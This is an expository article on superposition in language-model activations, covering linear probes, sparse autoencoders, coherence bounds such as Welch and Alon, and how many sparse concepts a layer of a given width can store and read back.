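# Superposition of sparse concepts in neural network activations, and the gap between concept count and dimension

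## Activation vectors, sparse concepts and superposition

Superposition means storing properties of an input along overlapping directions in a neural network layer's activations, so that some procedure can still recover them. It allows a layer to hold more properties than it has dimensions. The idea matters mainly to interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by looking inside it. When thousands of properties share the same activation values, a researcher can't read each property from its own value and must first separate them, and it is not obvious how many there are.

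### Activation space and concept space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector h, a list of d numbers. In large models, the width d is in the thousands. Each vector is a point in the d-dimensional activation space, which many machine-learning texts call the feature space.

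A concept is a property of the input that the layer may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Most interpretability papers call it a feature. If we could list all m concepts that a layer represents, we could also describe each input by a concept vector z in the m-dimensional concept space. Each entry of z is zero if the corresponding concept is absent, and otherwise measures how strongly it is present. The vector is sparse, meaning that only k of its m entries are nonzero, with k much smaller than m. If each concept is active with probability p, k averages pm.

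The standard model connects the two descriptions by a matrix:

h = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A has d rows and m columns, and its i-th column, aᵢ, is the direction of concept i. For a French text about a dog, h is the sum of the French direction, the dog direction and the directions of any other active concepts. The ratio m/d is the dimension gap. For example, a layer with 4,000 dimensions and a million concepts would have a gap of 250. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same notation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses d for the number of concepts and m for the number of dimensions, so a ratio copied from one paper to the other can be inverted.

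With at most d concepts, the columns of A can all be perpendicular, and projecting h onto a column of length 1 returns that concept's value exactly. With more than d concepts (a gap above 1), infinitely many concept vectors produce the same h. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three concepts are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no procedure can tell the two inputs apart. Sparsity makes recovery possible, because if at most one concept is active at a time, h points in a different direction for each concept.

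### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that h = Az holds, at least approximately, with meaningful concepts. The design of a network doesn't guarantee this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic, gave the hypothesis its current form, in which concepts correspond to directions and an activation vector is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its concept's value. The hypothesis requires only the map from concept values to activations to be linear, so the concepts themselves may be complicated functions of the text.

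Their main argument for expecting this is that linearly stored concepts are easy for the next layer to use. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, so a neuron can pick out a linearly stored concept in a single step, whereas a concept stored another way would take several. Garg and colleagues object that this argument conflates two claims. Linear representation is the claim that h = Az. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a single weighted sum of the activations returns zᵢ. The first can hold without the second, as a two-concept example below shows.

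*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version is well supported but hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a concept without a linear direction is not one of those the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a single model, layer, concept and dataset.

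A failed linear reading may mean only that the researcher has looked for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. When they used linear readings of its activations to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone, they were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when they instead read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

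The mathematical arguments that training should produce linear directions concern the final layer, just before the model scores possible next tokens, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and measurement as an open problem. Superposition requires only that the particular concepts under study have directions, so it does not depend on the strong version.

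### Many concepts, few at a time

The case for a large m starts from how much language models have evidently learned. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah considered a dictionary of 13 million directions learned from one of the company's Claude models. The dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, yet the model also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. If each neighbourhood holds a hundred or more such places, Olah reasoned, a full dictionary should be at least 100 times as large, with more than a billion directions.

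The case for a small k is simpler. Any one passage can express only a tiny fraction of what passages in general could express. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most are not part of a clause about music.

The second argument seems sound. The first is an extrapolation, because a model that can answer a question about a coffee shop need not give the shop its own direction. It might assemble the answer from more general concepts. There is also some evidence that models represent rare knowledge in a less orderly way. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, found that linear relations form between things that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between things that seldom do, such as companies and their chief executives. They tested relations between two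 items rather than single concepts, but most of a billion concepts would have to be rare.

The value of m also depends on what counts as a concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input qualifies, "cat plus car" counts as a concept just as much as "cat", and m has no limit. If only properties that people understand qualify, the definition leaves out any that a network has learned but people don't understand. The researchers settled, without much confidence, on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The mathematical results take the list of concepts as given, but anyone measuring a real model has to decide what belongs on it.

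### Origin of the idea

The idea that directions carry meaning became prominent with word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Such analogies often fail, however. Lee and colleagues note that one widely used set of embeddings solved 75 percent of them on an early test but under 30 percent on a broader one. Other researchers studied single neurons and found many that were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced one case through the image classifier InceptionV1. One layer had a neuron that detected cars from windows above wheels. The next layer had no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this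 superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial concepts. They also pointed to older, related ideas in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. Interest then grew quickly, from two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 to 447 in 2025, by Lee and colleagues' count.

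### Overlap and recovery

Elhage and colleagues defined superposition by the directions alone, in a way that any layer with m greater than d satisfies. That leaves open whether the stored concepts are of any use. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, added the missing part. On their definition, a set of concepts is in superposition when two conditions hold:

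1. Interference: the direction of each concept in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning any procedure that estimates concept values from h, recovers every concept in the set to a stated accuracy.

They measure accuracy by R², the share of a concept's variance that the decoder accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reading) / (variance of the concept)

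A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the researcher picks. Since the error is averaged over inputs, a decoder may fail badly on rare inputs and still meet this condition.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates overlap with five concepts in two dimensions, whose directions have length 1 and form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both active with value 1, projecting h onto the first direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour. Interference is not always harmful. Prieto and colleagues show that when concepts tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, a network can arrange their directions so that each contributes to the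 reading of the other.

It is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, but they are not. Take two concepts in two dimensions, each stored on its own neuron, so that a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

a₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and a₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

The first neuron now carries 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ and the second 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂. Both respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. The two directions are still orthogonal, however, so projecting h onto a₁ returns exactly z₁, whatever the value of z₂. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic even when the concept directions don't overlap. Overlap does imply polysemantic neurons when m exceeds d, because there are then more concepts than neurons and at least one neuron must respond to more than one concept.

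Whether to expect concepts to line up with neurons depends on the part of the network. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the neuron axes special, so training may align concepts with them. The residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, has no such special axes. Even when a neuron appears to have a meaning, this is weak evidence that concepts line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that most strongly activate a given direction and found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for neurons.

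Overlap between concept directions depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, while a general stretching of the space does not. It follows that if a d-dimensional layer has at most d concepts, with linearly independent directions, some stretching will make them all perpendicular. With more than d concepts, some overlap remains in every choice of coordinates. This is one reason to consider the gap between concept count and dimension as well as the angles.

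### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has m = 2 and d = 1, and one can work it out by hand. Elhage and colleagues introduced it, and Shi and colleagues calculated the accuracy of its decoders. Each concept is active, with value 1, with probability p, independently of the other. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is a single number:

h = z₁ − z₂

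One decoder uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. It estimates z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exactly right when neither concept is active and when only one is. When both are active they cancel, h is zero, and the decoder wrongly reports that both are absent. That happens with probability p², and each concept's squared error is then 1, so the mean squared error per concept is p². The variance of a concept that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p). Hence

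R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which approaches 1 as p shrinks.

A linear decoder multiplies h by a constant and adds a second constant. The best linear decoder for the first concept is p + h/2. Its R² is 1/2 for every p, because half the variance of h comes from z₁ and half from z₂. Making the concepts rarer shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so R² doesn't change.

For p = 0.01 the four possible inputs look like this:

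| z₁, z₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of z₁, z₂ | Best linear estimates of z₁, z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9801 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0099 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51, −0.49 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0099 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49, 0.51 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder reaches an R² of about 0.99, while the linear one stays at 0.5. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, where some decoder meets the tolerance but no linear decoder does. Sharing the dimension also gives a lower error than using it for one concept. If the layer stores the first concept perfectly and the decoder always reports the second as absent, the total squared error is p, or 0.01. With the shared arrangement and the ReLU decoder, the error is 2p², or 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller.

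These results depend on the concepts being rare. The ReLU decoder loses its advantage over the linear one at p = 1/3, and its R² is zero at p = 1/2. Even when the concepts are rare, no decoder can distinguish inputs that contain both from inputs that contain neither.

The limit of 1/2 applies to linear estimates of the concept's value. To tell only whether the concept is active, one can apply a threshold to the linear estimate, and the table shows that the result would be wrong only when both concepts are active. Applying a threshold is a nonlinear step. A poor linear fit therefore does not show that a concept is absent from a layer.

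### What linear probes and sparse autoencoders compute

Interpretability researchers mostly rely on two kinds of decoder. A linear probe looks for one concept that the researcher has named in advance. The researcher collects inputs, labels each for the concept, records the activation vectors, and fits a weight vector b and a constant c so that

ẑᵢ = b·h + c

comes as close as possible to the labels. Substituting h = Az shows what the probe picks up:

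b·h = zᵢ(b·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(b·aⱼ) over all other concepts j

A good probe for concept i makes b·aᵢ close to 1 and its products with the other concept directions small, so it need not point along aᵢ, and often should not. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" concept and a "happy" concept whose directions overlap. With the illustrative values a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), the probe b = (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for cat and 0 for happy. Such a probe exists for any two concepts in two dimensions, provided their directions do not lie on one line. When m is greater than d, no set of probes can eliminate interference for every concept at once.

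A probe is used to read a concept, while a direction is added to h to strengthen it. As Yao and colleagues observe, both are lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but they change differently under a change of coordinates. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the concept it finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish between finding a concept with a probe and showing that the network uses it, which only an intervention on the activations can do.

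A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network trained on a large collection of activation vectors from one layer, and it works in two steps:

u = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Du + c

The first step turns h into a longer list u of latents. The second tries to rebuild h as a sum of the columns of D, each weighted by its latent. Those columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise

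‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. Later designs replace the penalty with other ways of limiting the number of active latents. (In the usual vocabulary of autoencoders the first step is the encoder and the second the decoder. In the sense used here the first step is the decoder, because it is the one that estimates concept values.)

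Researchers hope that the columns of D match the concept directions and that the latents match the concept values, but the training objective does not require either. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, so that number does not measure m. Levine describes the underlying worry that an SAE may impose a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe, instead of recovering the concepts that the network uses.

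In the one-dimensional example, an SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still miss active concepts. An SAE with latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) and dictionary entries +1 and −1 contains the ReLU decoder worked out above. Its output, ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), equals h on every input, so its reconstruction error is zero. But when both concepts are active, h = 0 and both latents are zero, so the SAE detects neither concept.

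## Theory: how many nearly perpendicular directions a space holds

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer of width 4,096 has room for 4,096 concepts with no overlap. If we accept small overlaps, it has room for far more. The coherence of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different directions in it. Let μ be the largest coherence we accept. All directions below have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two directions is their inner product. At μ = 0.1, every pair must meet at an angle between about 84 and 96 degrees.

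Elhage and colleagues supported the idea of superposition by remarking that exp(d) "almost orthogonal" directions fit into d dimensions. Levine gives the more careful form exp(Ω(μ²d)), where Ω leaves a constant factor unspecified. At the width of a real layer, that constant and μ² can change the count from trillions of directions to a handful, so the derivation should include both.

### Random directions

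In the standard proof, a separate fair coin flip sets each coordinate of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d. Every direction then has length 1, because the squares of its d coordinates are each 1/d and add up to 1.

Now take two of these directions. In each coordinate their product is +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so their inner product is the average of d independent random signs. Such an average is usually close to zero, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it is not:

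P(|aᵢ·aⱼ| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m directions. The probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs, a step known as the union bound. Hence

P(some pair overlaps by μ or more) ≤ m(m − 1) exp(−dμ²/2) < m² exp(−dμ²/2)

If the last expression is at most 1, the probability of failure is below 1, so at least one outcome of the coin flips keeps every overlap below μ. Taking logarithms, this holds when

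d ≥ 4 ln(m)/μ², or equivalently m ≤ exp(dμ²/4)

At the limit, the proof shows only that a suitable set of directions exists. With a tenth as many directions, the coin flips produce a suitable set more than 99 percent of the time.

For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, the exponent dμ²/4 is 10.24 and m can be about 28,000, which gives a dimension gap of about 7. For μ = 0.2, the exponent is 40.96 and m can be about 6 × 10¹⁷.

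### Why the tolerance matters more than the width

The exponent is proportional to dμ², so doubling the width squares the number of directions, while doubling the tolerance raises it to the fourth power. If a layer holds 28,000 directions, doubling its width increases the number to about 780 million, while doubling the tolerance instead increases it to 6 × 10¹⁷. A figure for how many concepts fit into a layer therefore means little unless the acceptable overlap is specified.

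At low tolerances the formula guarantees few directions. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.05 it guarantees 12, although the space has 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones. At μ = 0.1 the guaranteed number exceeds the number of dimensions only above about 3,200 dimensions. Narrower layers may still have room for more directions than dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the width of the small version of GPT-2, the formula guarantees only six directions at μ = 0.1, but Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, puts the achievable number between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

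Papers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma instead of this proof. According to the lemma, N points in a space of any dimension can be mapped into d dimensions with all squared distances preserved to within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided d exceeds 8 ln(N)/ε². (The constant 8 varies between textbooks.) Applying it to a large set of perpendicular vectors and the origin gives nearly perpendicular vectors in the smaller space. Luisto calculated that in 768 dimensions, with overlaps up to 1/3, this guarantees 13 directions, while the coin-flip argument guarantees 1.8 billion. The lemma guarantees far fewer because it has to preserve the distances in an arbitrary set of points, which is much harder than keeping some directions nearly perpendicular. At μ = 0.1, it guarantees more than d directions only once d reaches about 30,000. The lemma does imply that the number of directions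 eventually grows exponentially with d, but we learn little from it about a layer with a few thousand dimensions.

The right μ depends on the decoder and on how many concepts are active together. If only one other concept is active, with value 1, the interference in a projection is at most μ. When several others are active, their interference can add up, so μ should be smaller.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

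The results so far show that a certain number of directions fits. Showing that more would not fit requires a lower bound on the overlap, which Shi and colleagues derive from AᵀA, the m × m matrix of all inner products.

Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at m/d each, which makes it at least m²/d. The sum of squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

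sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ m(m − d)/d

For the earlier pentagon of five directions in a plane, this minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a squared cosine of 0.095, and two others at 144 degrees, with a squared cosine of 0.655. These four squared cosines add up to 1.5, so the total for five directions is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches the minimum. Rearranging the directions can move overlap from one pair to another, but cannot remove it once m exceeds d.

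The sum has m(m − 1) terms, and the largest term must be at least as large as the average. This gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

Sets of directions that reach the Welch bound exactly are called equiangular tight frames, and every pair in them overlaps by the same amount. For example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have overlaps of 1/2 in size. The pentagon is not an equiangular tight frame, because its worst pair overlaps by 0.81, while the Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61.

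Equiangular tight frames are rare. Datta and Oldroyd (2018) point out in *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* that they are guaranteed to exist only for d + 1 directions. They can contain at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 paper on how superposition affects model error, uses this limit to argue that with too many concepts, some must overlap more than the typical 1/√d.

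For large m the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. This value separates two very different situations. Below it, the number of directions is tightly limited. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives the limit as

m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²) for μ < 1/√d

With d = 4,096 and overlaps of at most μ = 0.01, no more than 6,936 directions fit, about 1.7 times the number of dimensions. Raising μ to 1/64 (about 0.016) allows many more. *Deterministic Construction of RIP Matrices in Compressed Sensing from Constant Weight Codes* (2015) cites a construction that gives 262,144 directions within that limit at this width.

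Above 1/√d the Welch bound allows any number of directions, so it can't tell us whether exponential growth is the best possible. A theorem of Noga Alon nearly settles the matter. Its proof reuses the eigenvalue argument after one extra step, which raises every entry of AᵀA to a power p. The diagonal entries remain 1, while the others shrink to at most μᵖ. The number of nonzero eigenvalues grows from at most d to at most the binomial coefficient C(d + p − 1, p). Choose p large enough that μᵖ ≤ 1/√m. The squares of all the entries then add up to less than 2m, so by the earlier argument the new matrix has at least m/2 nonzero eigenvalues. It follows that m is at most 2C(d + p − 1, p), which works out to

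m ≤ exp(C d μ² ln(1/μ))

for some fixed constant C, as long as μ lies between about 1/√d and 1/2.

The random construction gives the same expression without the factor ln(1/μ). So for a fixed tolerance, the number of directions grows exponentially with d, but the largest possible exponent is still unknown, which in practice leaves a huge range for the number of directions. Welch published a family of bounds based on the same power step in 1974, and *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* (2016) sharpened them for real vectors. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, the sharper version limits m to about 10¹¹⁴. No layer could come near that number, so the known upper limits don't usefully restrict a real network at this tolerance.

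### Average and worst overlap

Coherence depends only on the pair of directions that overlaps most. Another measure takes each direction's largest overlap with any other and averages these values over all directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial concepts, uses this average to describe how much superposition its data contain. The two measures can differ considerably, because one pair of concepts may overlap heavily while most concepts have no close neighbour.

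For random directions, the average worst overlap between one direction and the m − 1 others can be calculated without generating any vectors. The squared cosine between two random directions follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution, which gives the probability F(t) that a pair overlaps by less than t. If the m − 1 overlaps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them stay below t is F(t)ᵐ⁻¹. The average worst overlap is then the integral of 1 − F(t)ᵐ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is roughly √(2 ln(m)/d) when m and d are large. The worst overlap in the whole set is larger, roughly √(4 ln(m)/d), because it is the maximum over about m²/2 pairs.

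The table compares two cases. The width of 768 is that of small GPT-2, and 8,192 is that of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

| Random directions (m) | Width (d) | Gap (m/d) | Average of each direction's worst overlap | Worst overlap in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 1.2 billion | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The 16,384 directions in the narrow space overlap more than the 10 trillion in the wide one, on both measures. Overlap depends on the logarithm of m, which only triples between the two rows, while the width grows more than tenfold. For the same reason, adding concepts at a fixed width increases overlap only modestly. A hundred times as many directions in 768 dimensions would raise the average from 0.15 to 0.18.

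The dimension gap is therefore a poor guide to how much two concepts interfere. Two concepts can interfere more in a small artificial model with a gap of 21 than in a large language model with a gap in the millions. This comparison assumes random directions in both models, but a trained network may place related concepts much closer together.

### Is random placement nearly optimal?

Comparing areas on the unit sphere gives an estimate of how many directions fit with overlaps of at most μ. The points whose overlap with a given direction or its opposite exceeds μ form two spherical caps, which together cover at most a fraction 2 exp(−dμ²/2) of the sphere. Dividing the whole sphere by this fraction gives about exp(dμ²/2) directions, ignoring the factor of 2. Setting this count equal to m and solving for μ gives √(2 ln(m)/d), the same as the average worst overlap of random directions. The count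 is not an upper limit, however, so this match does not show that random placement is almost impossible to beat.

But the cap count is a lower limit. Suppose we place directions one at a time, choosing each new one from the points of the sphere that the existing caps leave uncovered. We can continue until the caps cover the whole sphere, which takes at least as many directions as the count gives. *A remark on covering* (Temlyakov, 2013) uses this fact in reverse, to build coverings of a ball from the largest possible sets of directions. The number of directions can exceed the count because the caps may overlap, as long as each direction lies outside the caps of the others.

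Caps of half the angular radius cannot overlap, so they give an upper limit, but it is too high to be useful. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, Luisto obtains a limit of about 10⁷¹¹ directions. For exactly perpendicular directions (μ = 0), the same method gives about 10⁶¹⁸, although the true maximum is 4,096.

An explicit construction by Ronald DeVore shows that careful placement can beat both chance and the cap count. *Explicit construction of RIP matrices is Ramsey-hard* (Gamarnik, 2018) describes it for prime numbers, but it also works for powers of primes, such as 64. The 4,096 coordinates are arranged in a 64-by-64 grid, and its columns and rows are labeled with the elements of a finite field, a number system whose 64 elements can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. The graph of each polynomial f of degree at most 6 over this field passes through one point in each column. The direction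 for f has the value 1/8 at those 64 points and zero everywhere else, so its length is 1.

Two different polynomials of degree at most 6 agree at no more than six points. Each shared point adds 1/64 to the inner product, so no two directions overlap by more than 6/64, or 0.094. Each polynomial has seven coefficients with 64 choices each, so there are 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, directions. The coin-flip proof guarantees only 28,000 at the slightly looser tolerance of 0.1. The cap count, calculated with the exact area of the caps, can't be an upper limit because it is only about 7 billion, fewer than the polynomials give.

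The polynomial directions' advantage over random ones is much smaller when measured by overlap. If we placed 4.4 trillion directions in 4,096 dimensions at random, each direction's largest overlap with another would average about 0.12, and the largest overlap in the whole set would be about 0.16. For the polynomial directions, both figures are 0.094. The number of directions depends exponentially on the square of the overlap, so a modest difference in overlap corresponds to an enormous difference in the number of directions. An overlap of 0.094 may not be the lowest possible, since the sharpened Welch bounds show only that the worst pair among this many directions must overlap by at least 0.025.

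Structured constructions don't always fit more directions than random ones. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff, 2012) finds that the polynomial construction does better than the random one when the tolerance is small enough relative to the number of directions. If μ stays at 0.1 while the width grows, the coin-flip guarantee overtakes the polynomial construction at roughly 50,000 dimensions. The widest language model that Luisto lists has 18,432. At realistic widths and small tolerances, random placement can therefore fit far fewer directions than the optimum. Whether training finds better arrangements is an empirical question, although *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that trained token embeddings are packed more tightly than chance would give.

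### Directions that fit and sums that collide

All these counts compare directions two at a time, but an activation vector is usually a sum of several. The three directions at 120 degrees reach the Welch bound, so no three directions in a plane have a smaller worst overlap, but they still cancel when all three concepts are equally active, as in the earlier example. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation vector. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be present and none can be negative.

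Smaller overlaps don't rule out such collisions. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 unit vectors can be arranged so that every pair has an inner product of −1/4,096, and these vectors also sum to zero. This is harmless for sparse concepts because the cancellation requires all 4,097 to be active at once.

With the polynomial directions, two different sets of far fewer active concepts can produce the same h. Take a polynomial f and add each of the 64 field elements to it in turn. The resulting 64 graphs never meet, and together they cover every point of the grid exactly once, so their directions sum to the vector with 1/8 in all 4,096 coordinates. Any polynomial g that differs from f by more than a constant gives a second family with the same sum and no concepts in common with the first. Activating all 64 concepts of either family therefore produces the same h, and no decoder can tell which family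 is active, even though no two directions in the collection overlap by more than 0.094.

Random directions can do better here despite their larger overlaps. If we draw each coordinate from a normal distribution instead of flipping a coin, any 4,096 of the directions are linearly independent with probability 1. Two different concept vectors, each with at most 2,048 active concepts, then produce different activations, although the difference may be too small for a practical decoder to detect.

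## Theory: how many active concepts can be read back

A layer may have room for a million nearly perpendicular directions and still be unable to distinguish twenty active concepts. How many active concepts can be read back depends on the layer's width, the type of decoder, and whether the decoder must succeed on every input or only on most of them. The decoder may search for the sparsest explanation of h or just take one weighted sum per concept.

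The table gives the main results for m = 1,000,000 concepts with k = 20 active, an error of at most 0.5 in every reading, and a failure probability of 0.01 for the linear map on a given input. An error below 0.5 is small enough to tell whether an on-off concept is present. The last column instead fixes the width at 4,096 and gives the largest k that each result covers. All logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

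| Decoder | Guarantee covers | Width grows as | Width for k = 20 | Largest k at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | every k-sparse input | k log(m/k) | 216 × a constant | depends on the constant |
| Sparse optimization | a given input, with high probability | k log(m/k) | 458 | 227 |
| One linear map | every k-sparse input | k² log m | 88,000 | 4 |
| One linear map | a given input, with high probability | k log m | 3,060 | 26 |

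These widths are proven sufficient. Much less is known about which widths are necessary.

### Sparse optimization

Compressed sensing selects the concept vector z with the smallest sum of absolute values, |z₁| + |z₂| + …, among all those that satisfy Az = h. This method is called ℓ1 minimization or basis pursuit, and it can be carried out by linear programming.

For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane sum to zero, so if only the first concept is active, h = a₁ and the candidates are (1 + t, t, t) for any number t. The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, which is the right answer. If the first two concepts are active, h = −a₃, and the method picks (0, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 1, over the true (1, 1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 2. It would succeed here if it also required concept values to be nonnegative.

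Random directions in many dimensions do much better. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), a single matrix of normally distributed entries almost always lets linear programming recover every k-sparse vector exactly. In the worked case, k log(m/k) is 216. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) cites an explicit width of 2k log(m/k) + 5k/4, or 458 dimensions, for the easier task of recovering one given vector with high probability.

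*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) showed that any stable decoder needs at least a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions, whatever matrix it is paired with. A decoder is stable if, when many concepts are faintly active in addition to the k main ones, its total error is at most a constant times the total size of the faint values. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the argument is about information, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. Without the stability requirement, random directions in only 2k = 40 dimensions give every 20-sparse vector its own h, but a tiny error in h could then change the answer completely.

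### One linear map for every input

A layer that takes weighted sums can't solve an optimization problem in one step. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for linear readings to work. They require each concept to have a reading direction bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within ε of zᵢ for every k-sparse z with values between −1 and 1.

Their upper bound reads each concept along its own direction, so that bᵢ = aᵢ. Because aᵢ has length 1, concept i contributes exactly zᵢ to its own reading. Every other active concept adds an error no larger than its overlap with aᵢ. If every overlap is below ε/k, at most k such errors add up to less than ε. The problem is thus reduced to finding m directions with coherence ε/k, and the coin-flip construction provides them when

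d ≥ 4k² ln(m)/ε²

In the worked case, the permitted overlap is 0.5/20 = 0.025 and the width is about 88,000. The width grows like k² because the permitted overlap shrinks like 1/k and the width depends on the inverse square of the overlap. For a fixed k, the number of concepts still grows exponentially with d.

This construction might simply be wasteful, so Garg and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which holds for any choice of directions aᵢ and bᵢ. It concerns the m × m matrix M with entries bᵢ·aⱼ. The rank of M is at most d, and its diagonal entries must lie within ε of 1. Call two concepts an interfering pair if the reading of one picks up more than ε/k, here 0.025, from the other. The proof assumes that d is too small and derives a contradiction in three steps:

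1. Alon's theorem, which also limits how many nearly perpendicular directions fit, says that a matrix with large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Apply it to the part of M belonging to any group of m/(4k + 1) concepts, or about 12,346. If d is too small, the group must contain an interfering pair.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between each interfering pair. No group of 12,346 points is free of lines. Turán's theorem gives the fewest lines such a graph can have, which here is 2km, or 40 million. A million concepts share these lines, so at least one row of M has 40 entries larger than 0.025 in size.
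3. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 20 of those 40 entries have the same sign. Activate exactly those 20 concepts. Their interference adds up to more than 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, which breaks the guarantee.

Therefore d must be at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k), where the constant depends on ε. The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so the required d grows almost quadratically with k.

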